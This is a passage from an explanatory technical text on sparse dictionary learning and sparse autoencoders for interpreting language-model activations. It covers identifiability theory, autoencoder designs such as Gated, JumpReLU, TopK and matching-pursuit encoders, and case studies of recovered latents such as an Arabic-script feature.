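Suppose that a feature's true direction is (0.8, 0.6), the current estimate is (1, 0), and two activation vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, 1.2), use only this direction. The coding step gives them strengths 0.8 and 1.6 and leaves errors of (0, 0.6) and (0, 1.2). No other direction contributes, so the remainders in the update step are the two full vectors. The best fit to them is the direction (0.8, 0.6) with strengths 1 and 2, so the estimate is correct after one round. With real data, errors in the other directions carry over into the remainders, so the algorithm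 needs many rounds and may settle on a wrong dictionary.

The original K-SVD was too slow for language models. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, sped it up by a factor of up to 10,000, partly by updating many directions in parallel. Their version learned 4,096 directions from 2.6 million Gemma 2 2B activation vectors in about 8 minutes. They estimate that the original would have taken more than 30 days.

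They compared the method with sparse autoencoders on six SAEBench measures, allowing 20, 40 or 80 active directions per vector. With 4,096 directions, it beat the early ReLU autoencoders on nearly every measure except autointerpretability, which is how well a short description captures when a direction is active. It was roughly level with newer autoencoders, again except on autointerpretability. On DINOv2-B, an image network, it explained 81.7 percent of the variance, compared with 79.4 percent for an autoencoder. The autoencoder was better at recognising a known category from a single direction, with 93.2 percent accuracy compared with 89.3 percent.

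Valentin and colleagues suggest that such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. The scores may also be too coarse to show which dictionary is better, and both methods would fail if activation vectors were not sparse sums. Some directions in the K-SVD dictionaries were nearly identical. For such a dictionary, the guarantee based on the largest overlap covers only one active direction at a time. A version that learned its directions in successive groups had fewer near-duplicates and better autointerpretability, but was slightly worse on two other measures.

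### Can a solver be too strong?

When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2023, they chose a sparse autoencoder over these older algorithms, partly because of scale and partly because an iterative method might be powerful enough to find features that the network cannot read. Stanford AI Lab quotes the second reason in its account of DB-KSVD. Bricken and colleagues were certain that the network was not solving compressed sensing problems exactly, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles every case efficiently.

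NP-hardness is weak support for this worry, because it concerns the worst case, and basis pursuit solves well-conditioned cases efficiently. Better support is that one-step readout needs a wider layer than sparse optimisation does, so a layer could contain features that an optimiser can find but the next layer cannot read in one step. But as Vompa argues, a network could decode these features gradually over many layers.

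Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report an experiment in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that bears on this indirectly. They trained several autoencoders on the same data and measured how closely pairs agreed on which latents were active, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect agreement). They then kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the one-step encoders with a stronger solver, orthogonal matching pursuit. On artificial data with 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions, this change raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.91. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, it lowered agreement from 0.63 to 0.40. These figures are for autoencoders that allow negative strengths, but ordinary autoencoders showed the same pattern.

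If Pythia's activations were clean sparse sums that only a strong solver could decode, the stronger solver should have done better on them too. It did not, which is some evidence against there being many hidden features that only a strong solver could find. The evidence is not strong, because matching pursuit is greedy and two runs can agree on a wrong answer.

A weak solver does not guarantee that the network uses the features it finds, either. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, in suitable random one-layer networks, a linear readout can detect whether any given pair of on-off features is active together. Those networks were not trained to compute such combinations, and nothing later in them uses the result. Restricting the solver is therefore a poor substitute for testing use directly. Researchers could let a strong solver propose directions and then check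 whether changing the activation along them changes the network's output.

### When the data determine the directions

More than one dictionary may fit the data, whichever solver is used. For example, two features might have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths that are zero or positive. Another dictionary contains (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Taking the dot product of each activation vector with these directions and applying a ReLU gives strengths that rebuild the vector exactly, although none of the three matches either feature's direction.

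| Active features | Sum of strengths, true dictionary | Sum of strengths, rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One, at strength 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both, at strength 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction error cannot distinguish the two dictionaries, but an L1 penalty can. The penalty is lower for the true dictionary if the features usually occur apart, but lower for the rival if both features are present on more than about 41 percent of the inputs that contain either. Identifiability theorems therefore need assumptions about how features occur as well as about their directions.

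Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the negative half of this for sparse autoencoders and several related methods. They assume that activation vectors are exact sums of unit-length feature directions with non-negative strengths, and that each feature is rare. They approximate the training loss by the error on inputs with a single active feature. This approximate loss can reach zero even when the dictionary contains no true feature. The error bound on the approximation is useful only when the average number of active features per input is well below one, far fewer than the 20 to 80 active directions in the comparisons above. However, the example shows that the ambiguity can also exist when several features are active.

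Training can also stop before reaching the best reconstruction. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other never activates. Small changes to the active latent bring no improvement, and the inactive one receives no training signal. Their remedy is to tie some latents to feature directions, so at least some of those directions must be known in advance.

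### Premises that guarantee recovery

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a positive result. Their premises are that

- every activation vector is an exact sum of features with non-negative strengths;
- at most a small, fixed number of features are active at once;
- a feature has a substantial average strength when it is present;
- no two features occur together often; and
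- the feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Any other dictionary that meets these conditions either matches the true one, apart from order, scale and a small error, or splits some features into parts that combine to give the original. This holds even if the number of features is not known beforehand.

The co-occurrence premise is the hardest to satisfy. With n features, any one of them must be present in well under 1/√n of the cases where any other is present. For 100,000 features, that limit is 0.3 percent. "Christmas" and "December" easily exceed it, as would any pair in which one feature is a special case of the other.

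Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training procedure finds the directions. The proof further assumes that the directions are random, that features occur with similar frequency, and that there are enough latents, each trained independently of the others. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent, so the limit matters in practice, at least for this algorithm.

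Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, concluding that autoencoders generally recover the true features only under extreme sparsity. They study an autoencoder that encodes and decodes with the same weights and has no learned constants or sparsity penalty. The features are independent, and the directions of those that overlap form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The true directions are then an optimal solution, but the autoencoder can still get the strengths wrong. For three features 120 degrees apart, it turns strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.3, 0 and 0. It recovers the features fully only in the limit where at most one is active at a time. In that limit, the solution is also unique if there are as many latents as features.

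This negative result mainly concerns strengths, and the autoencoder causes only some of the failures. In the triangle, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so no decoder could determine which set was correct. When only two of the three features are active, non-negative basis pursuit recovers the correct strengths, so the failure there comes from the autoencoder's one-step encoder.

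Nelson and colleagues define identifiability differently, as agreement between independent training runs on unlimited data. Runs that disagree cannot all be right, so agreement is necessary for recovering the true features, but it is not sufficient. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so a dictionary that is stable across runs does not guarantee agreement.

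Their positive theorem has four premises. Both autoencoders must reconstruct almost every input to within a small error. Each dictionary must satisfy the restricted isometry property, but only for the combined set of latents active on any two inputs, not for every possible group. The latents must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. Their strengths must also vary freely within each combination. The two autoencoders' dictionaries and latent strengths then agree, apart from order and sign, within a margin that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

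None of these theorems explains why a network would represent properties of the world as a linear sum. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained for classification learns the variables underlying its data up to a linear mixture, and that compressed sensing then separates the mixture. The preprint version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), assumes that some function generates the data from the underlying variables, that the network's task depends on all of them, that training reaches a global optimum, and that the path from variables to activations is invertible. The separation step also requires the variables to be sparse.

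Sparsity also matters to the invertibility premise, because a linear map into fewer dimensions cannot be invertible for every combination of variables. Klindt and colleagues show that an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for pictures of each alone. They found the same additivity across ten examples, which supports the conclusion in those cases but does not test the premises.

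### Which premises can be checked

| Premise | Needed by | Check on a real language model |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconstruction error | Nelson and colleagues | Direct measurement |
| Restricted isometry for latents that occur | Nelson and colleagues | Approximate measurement on the learned dictionary |
| Varied combinations of latents | Nelson and colleagues | Partial, from a large sample of inputs |
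| Few active features, low co-occurrence | Chen and colleagues | Only for latents, or for properties labelled in advance |
| Nearly perpendicular feature directions | Chen and colleagues | Only for the learned directions |
| Activations as exact sums of features | Chen, Cui, Tang and their colleagues | None without knowing the features |
| Global optimum, invertible path from world to activations | Klindt and colleagues | None |

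The premises of Nelson and colleagues' theorem are the easiest to check because they concern the trained autoencoder, not the unknown features. On Pythia-160M, the mean squared reconstruction error was 0.15 to 0.18 for activation vectors of length 1, so the premise that the error is small is far from met. They also measured restricted isometry as an average over selected groups of latents, but the theorem depends on the worst group that occurs.

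Using latents to check the theorem's other premises is circular if the aim is to find out whether the latents are the true features. In particular, the experimenter sets the number of active latents, either directly or through the sparsity penalty, so it is weak evidence of how many features are active. Using properties that people can label in advance partly avoids this circularity. If a model has a feature for English text, it is active on far more than 0.3 percent of tokens, and it accompanies most features for English words nearly every time they occur. Chen and colleagues' co-occurrence premise is therefore almost certainly false for large language models. This means their theorem does not guarantee recovery, though recovery may still succeed because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

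## How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse coding and K-SVD run a new search for the active directions in each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a fixed formula, which it learns together with the dictionary. The formula computes the strengths of all latents in one pass, so researchers can apply it to billions of vectors.

### Encoder and decoder

For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

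z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first equation is the encoder. Each latent i has a reading vector uᵢ, row i of the matrix U. The encoder takes the dot product uᵢ·h, adds a learned constant bᵢ and applies a simple nonlinear function σ (the ReLU in the original design). The result zᵢ is the strength of latent i.

The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the columns dᵢ of D are the dictionary directions and c is a learned offset. Many versions subtract c from h before encoding, which has the same effect as changing b.

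The experimenter chooses the number of latents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model whose activation vectors had 512 dimensions. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of these vectors.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a single set of vectors for both jobs, so that uᵢ = dᵢ. This halves the memory needed and makes clear which vector to treat as the feature's direction. Sharing the vectors did not hurt performance on the residual stream but somewhat reduced it on the neurons inside a layer. Most later designs learn the two sets separately. As the two-star example showed, the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the feature's own direction, because it has to avoid the directions of other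 features.

Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty from sparse coding. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but gradient training cannot use that count without modification. A small change in a latent's strength almost never changes the count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

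As in sparse coding, the dictionary directions must have a fixed length, here 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without switching off any latents.

### One training step

Suppose we apply an autoencoder with three latents to a two-dimensional layer. Its reading vectors start out equal to its dictionary directions, every bᵢ is −0.1, and c is zero. The activation vector is h = (1.1, 0.3).

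| Latent | Direction | Dot product with h | After adding b | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.0 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1.0, 0.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty, with λ = 0.1, is 0.12, so the loss is 0.14.

Gradient descent now moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first dictionary direction moves towards the error and becomes (1.02, 0.02). Rescaling it to length 1 gives about (1.00, 0.02). The second direction moves a fifth as far, because its latent was a fifth as active. The offset c moves to (0.02, 0.02).

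The step also changes the encoder. Raising z₁ by a small amount δ would reduce the squared error by 0.2δ and increase the penalty by 0.1δ, so the step raises b₁ from −0.1 to −0.09 and shifts u₁ slightly towards h. The same happens for latent 2. Latent 3 was inactive, so the step doesn't change it. After the step, the loss on this vector is about 0.13.

Real training averages such steps over large batches. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 131,072 tokens per step in most of their experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Like Bricken and colleagues, they removed the part of each gradient that would only change a dictionary direction's length, since the rescaling would undo that change.

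### The first test on known features

A dictionary can reconstruct the data well without containing the true feature directions, so it was not obvious that this procedure would find them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether it would in Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and combined an average of about five into each artificial activation vector. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

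A dictionary's score is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary direction. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while a random one with 512 directions would score about 0.2. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller λ, it could reconstruct the vectors well and still miss the features. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features did nearly as well, though larger ones needed a larger λ.

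This result was encouraging, but the score counts only the best match for each true direction. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could score 1 even if it contained more than 3,500 false directions alongside all 512 true ones. The artificial data was also constructed to fit the model of sparse sums. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge got such different results when they applied the method to a small language model that they called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

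### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that is easiest to see with one latent. Suppose a feature is present at strength f and the latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is then (f − z)² + λz. Its derivative with respect to z is −2(f − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = f − λ/2

If f is less than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. The penalty therefore removes the weakest features and subtracts λ/2 from the strength of the rest. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with λ = 1, where a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.5. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 loses 5 percent of its strength, but one of strength 0.1 loses half.

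The amount of shrinkage changes when directions overlap. When two of the three directions at 120 degrees are active at equal strength, they partly cancel, so lowering both strengths adds less reconstruction error. Solving the same equations shows that each strength then shrinks by λ, twice as much as when a feature is active alone. The shrinkage follows from the loss, so a perfect solver would produce it too.

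Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed and recalculating only the strengths. For ReLU autoencoders, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder had produced, as expected from shrinkage. Correcting the strengths improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to a design without the L1 penalty. The penalty can also cause the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which correcting the strengths can't fix.

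### Separating presence from size

The strength zᵢ tells the decoder both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into two parts in their Gated SAE:

- the gate, which switches latent i on if uᵢ·h plus a constant is greater than zero
- the size, which is the ReLU of a rescaled uᵢ·h plus a different constant

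The latent's strength is the size if the gate is on and zero otherwise. The gate and the size use the same reading vector, so each latent needs only two additional parameters.

The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore pass the gate's input through a ReLU and apply the L1 penalty to the resulting values. They also train these values to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that the gate learns to detect features that matter for reconstruction. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the dictionary, so it doesn't change the dictionary's directions.

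They tested the design on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs need up to 50 percent more computation per training step, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more latents. The gated versions still needed only about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations similarly well, and shrinkage disappeared. Shi and colleagues point out that most of the improvement came from better directions and only a small part from correcting the strengths. In a small blind test, human raters found the latents of both designs about equally interpretable.

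### Learned thresholds

A Gated SAE with shared reading vectors is equivalent to a one-step encoder with a different nonlinearity, the JumpReLU. The JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise returns zero.

The threshold also solves a problem that an ordinary ReLU has even without an L1 penalty. Suppose interference often produces a reading of 0.2 when a feature is absent. A ReLU encoder can suppress this by adding a constant of −0.3, but then it outputs 0.7 for a true strength of 1. Scaling up the reading vector can correct that output to 1, but a true strength of 0.6 then gives 0.48. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 suppresses the interference and outputs both strengths correctly.

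*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced autoencoders that learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents directly. That number changes in jumps for a single activation vector, but its average over many vectors falls smoothly as a threshold rises. The slope depends on how many readings lie close to the threshold, so training estimates it from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold. If 20 out of 1,000 readings lie in a window 0.01 wide, raising the threshold by 0.001 should switch the latent off on about 2 of the 1,000 vectors. The window's width has to be tuned, because too narrow a window contains few readings and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window makes it biased.

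### Fixing the number of active latents

A TopK SAE also avoids the L1 penalty, by setting the number of active latents in advance. Its encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey proposed this design in 2013, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models. It was comparable to the Gated SAE and gave better reconstructions than ReLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents, an advantage that grew with autoencoder size. When Gao and colleagues recalculated the strengths as before, they found no systematic shrinkage.

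TopK forces every token to use exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the text is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal. They also found that the dictionary adapts to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more active latents afterward improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it much worse. With a large k (512 in a layer of 768 dimensions), many latents were active on a large share of tokens and were noticeably less interpretable.

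*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxed the requirement that every activation vector have exactly k active latents, requiring only an average of k. For a batch of B vectors, the encoder keeps the kB largest latent activations in the whole batch, so some vectors get more than k active latents and others fewer. This improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity.

The table applies the four rules to the readings of four latents on two inputs.

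| Rule | Input A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | Input B: 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a constant of −0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 on average | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.15, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |

Under BatchTopK, the strengths of an input's latents depend on the other inputs in the batch, which would make it awkward to analyse a single text. After training, researchers therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold.

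### Designs in use in 2026

By late 2026, the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty served mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues. The largest public collections use newer designs. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, for Google's open Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, use JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK. BatchTopK is common in new research. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every autoencoder it trains, and Matryoshka SAEs, described in a later section, also use it.

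No design is best on every measure. JumpReLU has the strongest reported reconstructions for a given number of active latents, but it needs the most tuning. TopK is easier to use because the experimenter sets k directly, commonly to between 32 and 150. Barez and colleagues warn that comparisons with the old baseline partly measure that baseline's shrinkage, and that better reconstruction does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful. Autoencoders of the same design can also differ considerably if they start from different random weights, and few comparisons have checked whether designs differ by more than this.

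Gao and colleagues use an extreme case to show why reconstruction is a poor goal by itself. An autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could give every activation vector its own direction. It would reconstruct the vectors perfectly but reveal nothing about their structure.

### Dead latents

In the training step above, latent 3 was inactive, so it did not change. A latent that is inactive on every vector never receives a training signal and stays inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in the last 10 million tokens. Latents can become dead because of poor starting weights, a strong sparsity penalty early in training, or competition from latents that already account for the most common patterns.

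Dead latents waste computation and make the dictionary smaller than it appears. Anthropic trained one autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were alive.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling. They periodically found latents that had long been inactive and reset their reading vectors to match activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They started each reading vector parallel to its dictionary direction, so that a latent initially responds to the pattern it can help rebuild. They also added a second loss that trains the dead latents with the largest readings, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. This loss gives dead latents a training signal and adds about 10 percent to the computation.

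Without such measures, up to 90 percent of latents died in their tests of smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2 activations. Using both measures removed most of the dead latents in those tests. With both, only 7 percent of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

An autoencoder with few dead latents uses nearly all of its dictionary, but each latent may not match a feature. The usual definition of a dead latent could also work against very rare features. A latent for a property that occurs once in 100 million tokens would count as dead most of the time, and the second loss would then push it towards fitting something more common.

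### What the one-step encoder loses

All these designs compute each reading with a single dot product, and the accuracy they lose by doing so is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the gap by comparing the encoder's strengths with the best sparse strengths for the same dictionary, averaged over activation vectors. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to find the best strengths and has learned to do so.

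*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions and any two or more can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a better solver would succeed.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why. Suppose latent 1 must equal the strength of feature 1 whenever that feature is active. If feature 2 is also active, its strength must not affect the reading, so u₁ must be perpendicular to w₂, and likewise to w₃. But w₂ and w₃ are not parallel, so the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is zero, and with u₁ = 0 the reading does not depend on feature 1 either. Changing the nonlinearity to TopK or JumpReLU does not help, because both set some readings to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

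O'Neill and colleagues measured the size of the gap, which the theorem does not give, on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They first trained encoders directly on the true strengths, so the encoders did not have to learn a dictionary. An encoder with an additional hidden layer reached a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than the standard one. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, sparse coding beat the autoencoder by more than 10 percent, and the gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. About half the true strengths in this data were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative numbers, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap for features that are never negative.

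O'Neill and colleagues then trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents: a standard encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and an iterative solver. A language model described 500 latents from each, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the iterative solver did poorly because they had not tuned it well. The encoder with a hidden layer also reconstructed slightly better with fewer active latents. This is evidence that a stronger encoder does not have to find less interpretable latents, though it does not show that GPT-2 uses what the stronger encoder found.

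### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If the encoder were the only problem, one could train an ordinary autoencoder, keep its dictionary and find the strengths with a better solver. Two studies from 2026 tried this and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested orthogonal matching pursuit as the solver on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The paper scored how well each language model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activation vectors, with 1 meaning as well as before. With the most heavily compressed dictionaries, the solver raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen and 0.118 on Llama, recovering most of the difference from larger dictionaries. It was about 140 times slower, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

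*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used artificial data to measure how well each method recovered the true feature strengths. A better solver did not close the gap when it used the autoencoder's dictionary. Sparse coding did much better when it learned its own dictionary, so the study concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A better solver can improve the reconstruction from almost any dictionary, even one with wrong directions, but it cannot find the strength of a feature whose direction is missing. The encoder may still be the original cause of errors in the directions, because the dictionary adapts during training to the strengths that the encoder supplies, which may themselves be wrong. This could also help explain the result by Nelson and colleagues in the previous section, where a stronger solver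 made autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M agree less about which latents were active.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

If the encoder's errors do damage the dictionary, the better solver has to be used during training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* does this with MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. Training adjusts the dictionary directions by backpropagating through all of those steps.

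Suppose a dictionary contains a general direction (1, 0, 0) and two more specific ones, A = (0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The general feature is active at strength 1.5 and A at strength 1, so the activation vector is (1.5, 1, 0). An encoder that takes dot products with these directions gets 1.5, 1 and 0.8, and the 0.8 is a false signal for B. Matching pursuit selects the general direction first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then selects and subtracts A, which leaves the zero vector, so B's reading falls to zero. With three directions in three dimensions, an ordinary encoder could also learn reading vectors that avoid the false signal, but in a layer with more features than dimensions it cannot avoid every false signal.

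The first test used a hierarchy of 20 known features: 11 general ones, three of which had three specific features each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the directions of specific features with those of their general features. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between features on the same level. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them when the specific features overlapped only moderately, but failed when they overlapped strongly.

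With the same number of active latents, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other designs on four image networks. The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but those it selected for the same input overlapped less. On networks trained on both images and captions, ordinary sparse autoencoders learned mostly separate latents for the two, while MP-SAE found more that responded to both.

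The number of active latents is also adjustable after training. Each additional step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can run the encoder until the reconstruction is good enough. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can get worse when it uses more latents than it did in training.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* does not claim that MP-SAE is better for every purpose, and its evidence would not support that claim. The main tests were on images, and the method assumes that features can be removed one after another, which may not suit features without a hierarchy. It is also slower, because each step compares the remainder with the dictionary again. The greedy search can still make a wrong first choice, as it did with the false star at 0.3. Unlike a telescope's blur patterns, the dictionary can change during training so that such mistakes become rarer. This improves the reconstructions, but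 the learned directions then reflect the search method as well as the network.

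## What has been recovered from language models

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers still have to find out what each latent is evidence of. A latent is describable if a person can say in a few words what the texts that activate it have in common. It tracks a property if it is active when the property is present and inactive otherwise. The network uses it if changing its strength changes the output as the description predicts. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and Shi and colleagues note that a feature with a good description may play no part in the network's computation.

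### From one layer to large models

The early results date from 2023 and 2024. Bricken and colleagues focused on one autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. They set aside 168 latents that never activated in 100 million tokens and 292 that activated less than once per million tokens.

One author scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The sample included weak activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in the texts that activate them most. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the author could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

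In an automated test, a language model read a description of each latent or neuron and guessed which output tokens it makes more likely. The model was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The advantage of latents over neurons is smaller here than in the human scores, and this test, unlike the human scoring, measures effects on the network's output.

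In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to errors in computer code, flattery and deception. The dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

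Most researchers cannot train dictionaries of this size, so they rely on public collections. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes for each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. Qwen-Scope added a collection for the Qwen models in 2026.

| Project | Model | Latents per dictionary | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | The only one |
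| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Middle |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 128,000 to 16 million | Five sixths of the way through |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | All |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | All |

### The Arabic-script latent

One latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary is active on text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. It is a good test case because a computer can recognise Arabic characters without using the latent.

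Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. In a million tokens, about 1,300 would be in Arabic script, and the latent would be active on at most about 300 others. Most of these false activations are weak. When the latent is barely active, only 25 percent of the tokens are in Arabic script, but above a strength of 5 the share is 98 percent. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weak false activations could come from interference, which the latent would pick up if its dictionary direction were at a slight angle to the true one.

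The latent is more specific than sensitive. It often misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second Arabic latent is active in exactly those places. When a character spans two tokens, the latent is active only on the second. Across 40 million tokens, its strength correlates at 0.74 with the computer's labels. "Arabic script" is therefore a good short description, but a monitor relying on this latent alone would miss some Arabic text.

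No single neuron matches the Arabic latent. The most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from different random weights, and its dictionary contained a very similar latent. They repeated the analysis for three other latents.

| Latent | Correlation with computer labels | Correlation with closest latent from the second model |
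|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64, a way of writing data as text | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the computer-generated labels also included hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. The high correlations between models show that these latents are not accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same data, so the correlations might reflect the data more than how the networks process it. Bricken and colleagues chose all four latents because they were easy to label, and most latents have no independent labels to check them against.

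### Raising and removing a latent

An autoencoder learns only from activation vectors. Its latents could describe regularities in the text that no later part of the network reads. To test for use, researchers change a latent's strength while the model runs. They replace zᵢ with a chosen value α, rebuild the vector, and add back the reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, the result is

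h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the previous section's training example, h was (1.1, 0.3) and latent 1 had direction (1, 0) and strength 1.0. Setting that strength to 5 gives (5.1, 0.3), and setting it to zero gives (0.1, 0.3).

When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent in this way, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting punctuation shared with other scripts. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. For this latent, all three claims have good support.

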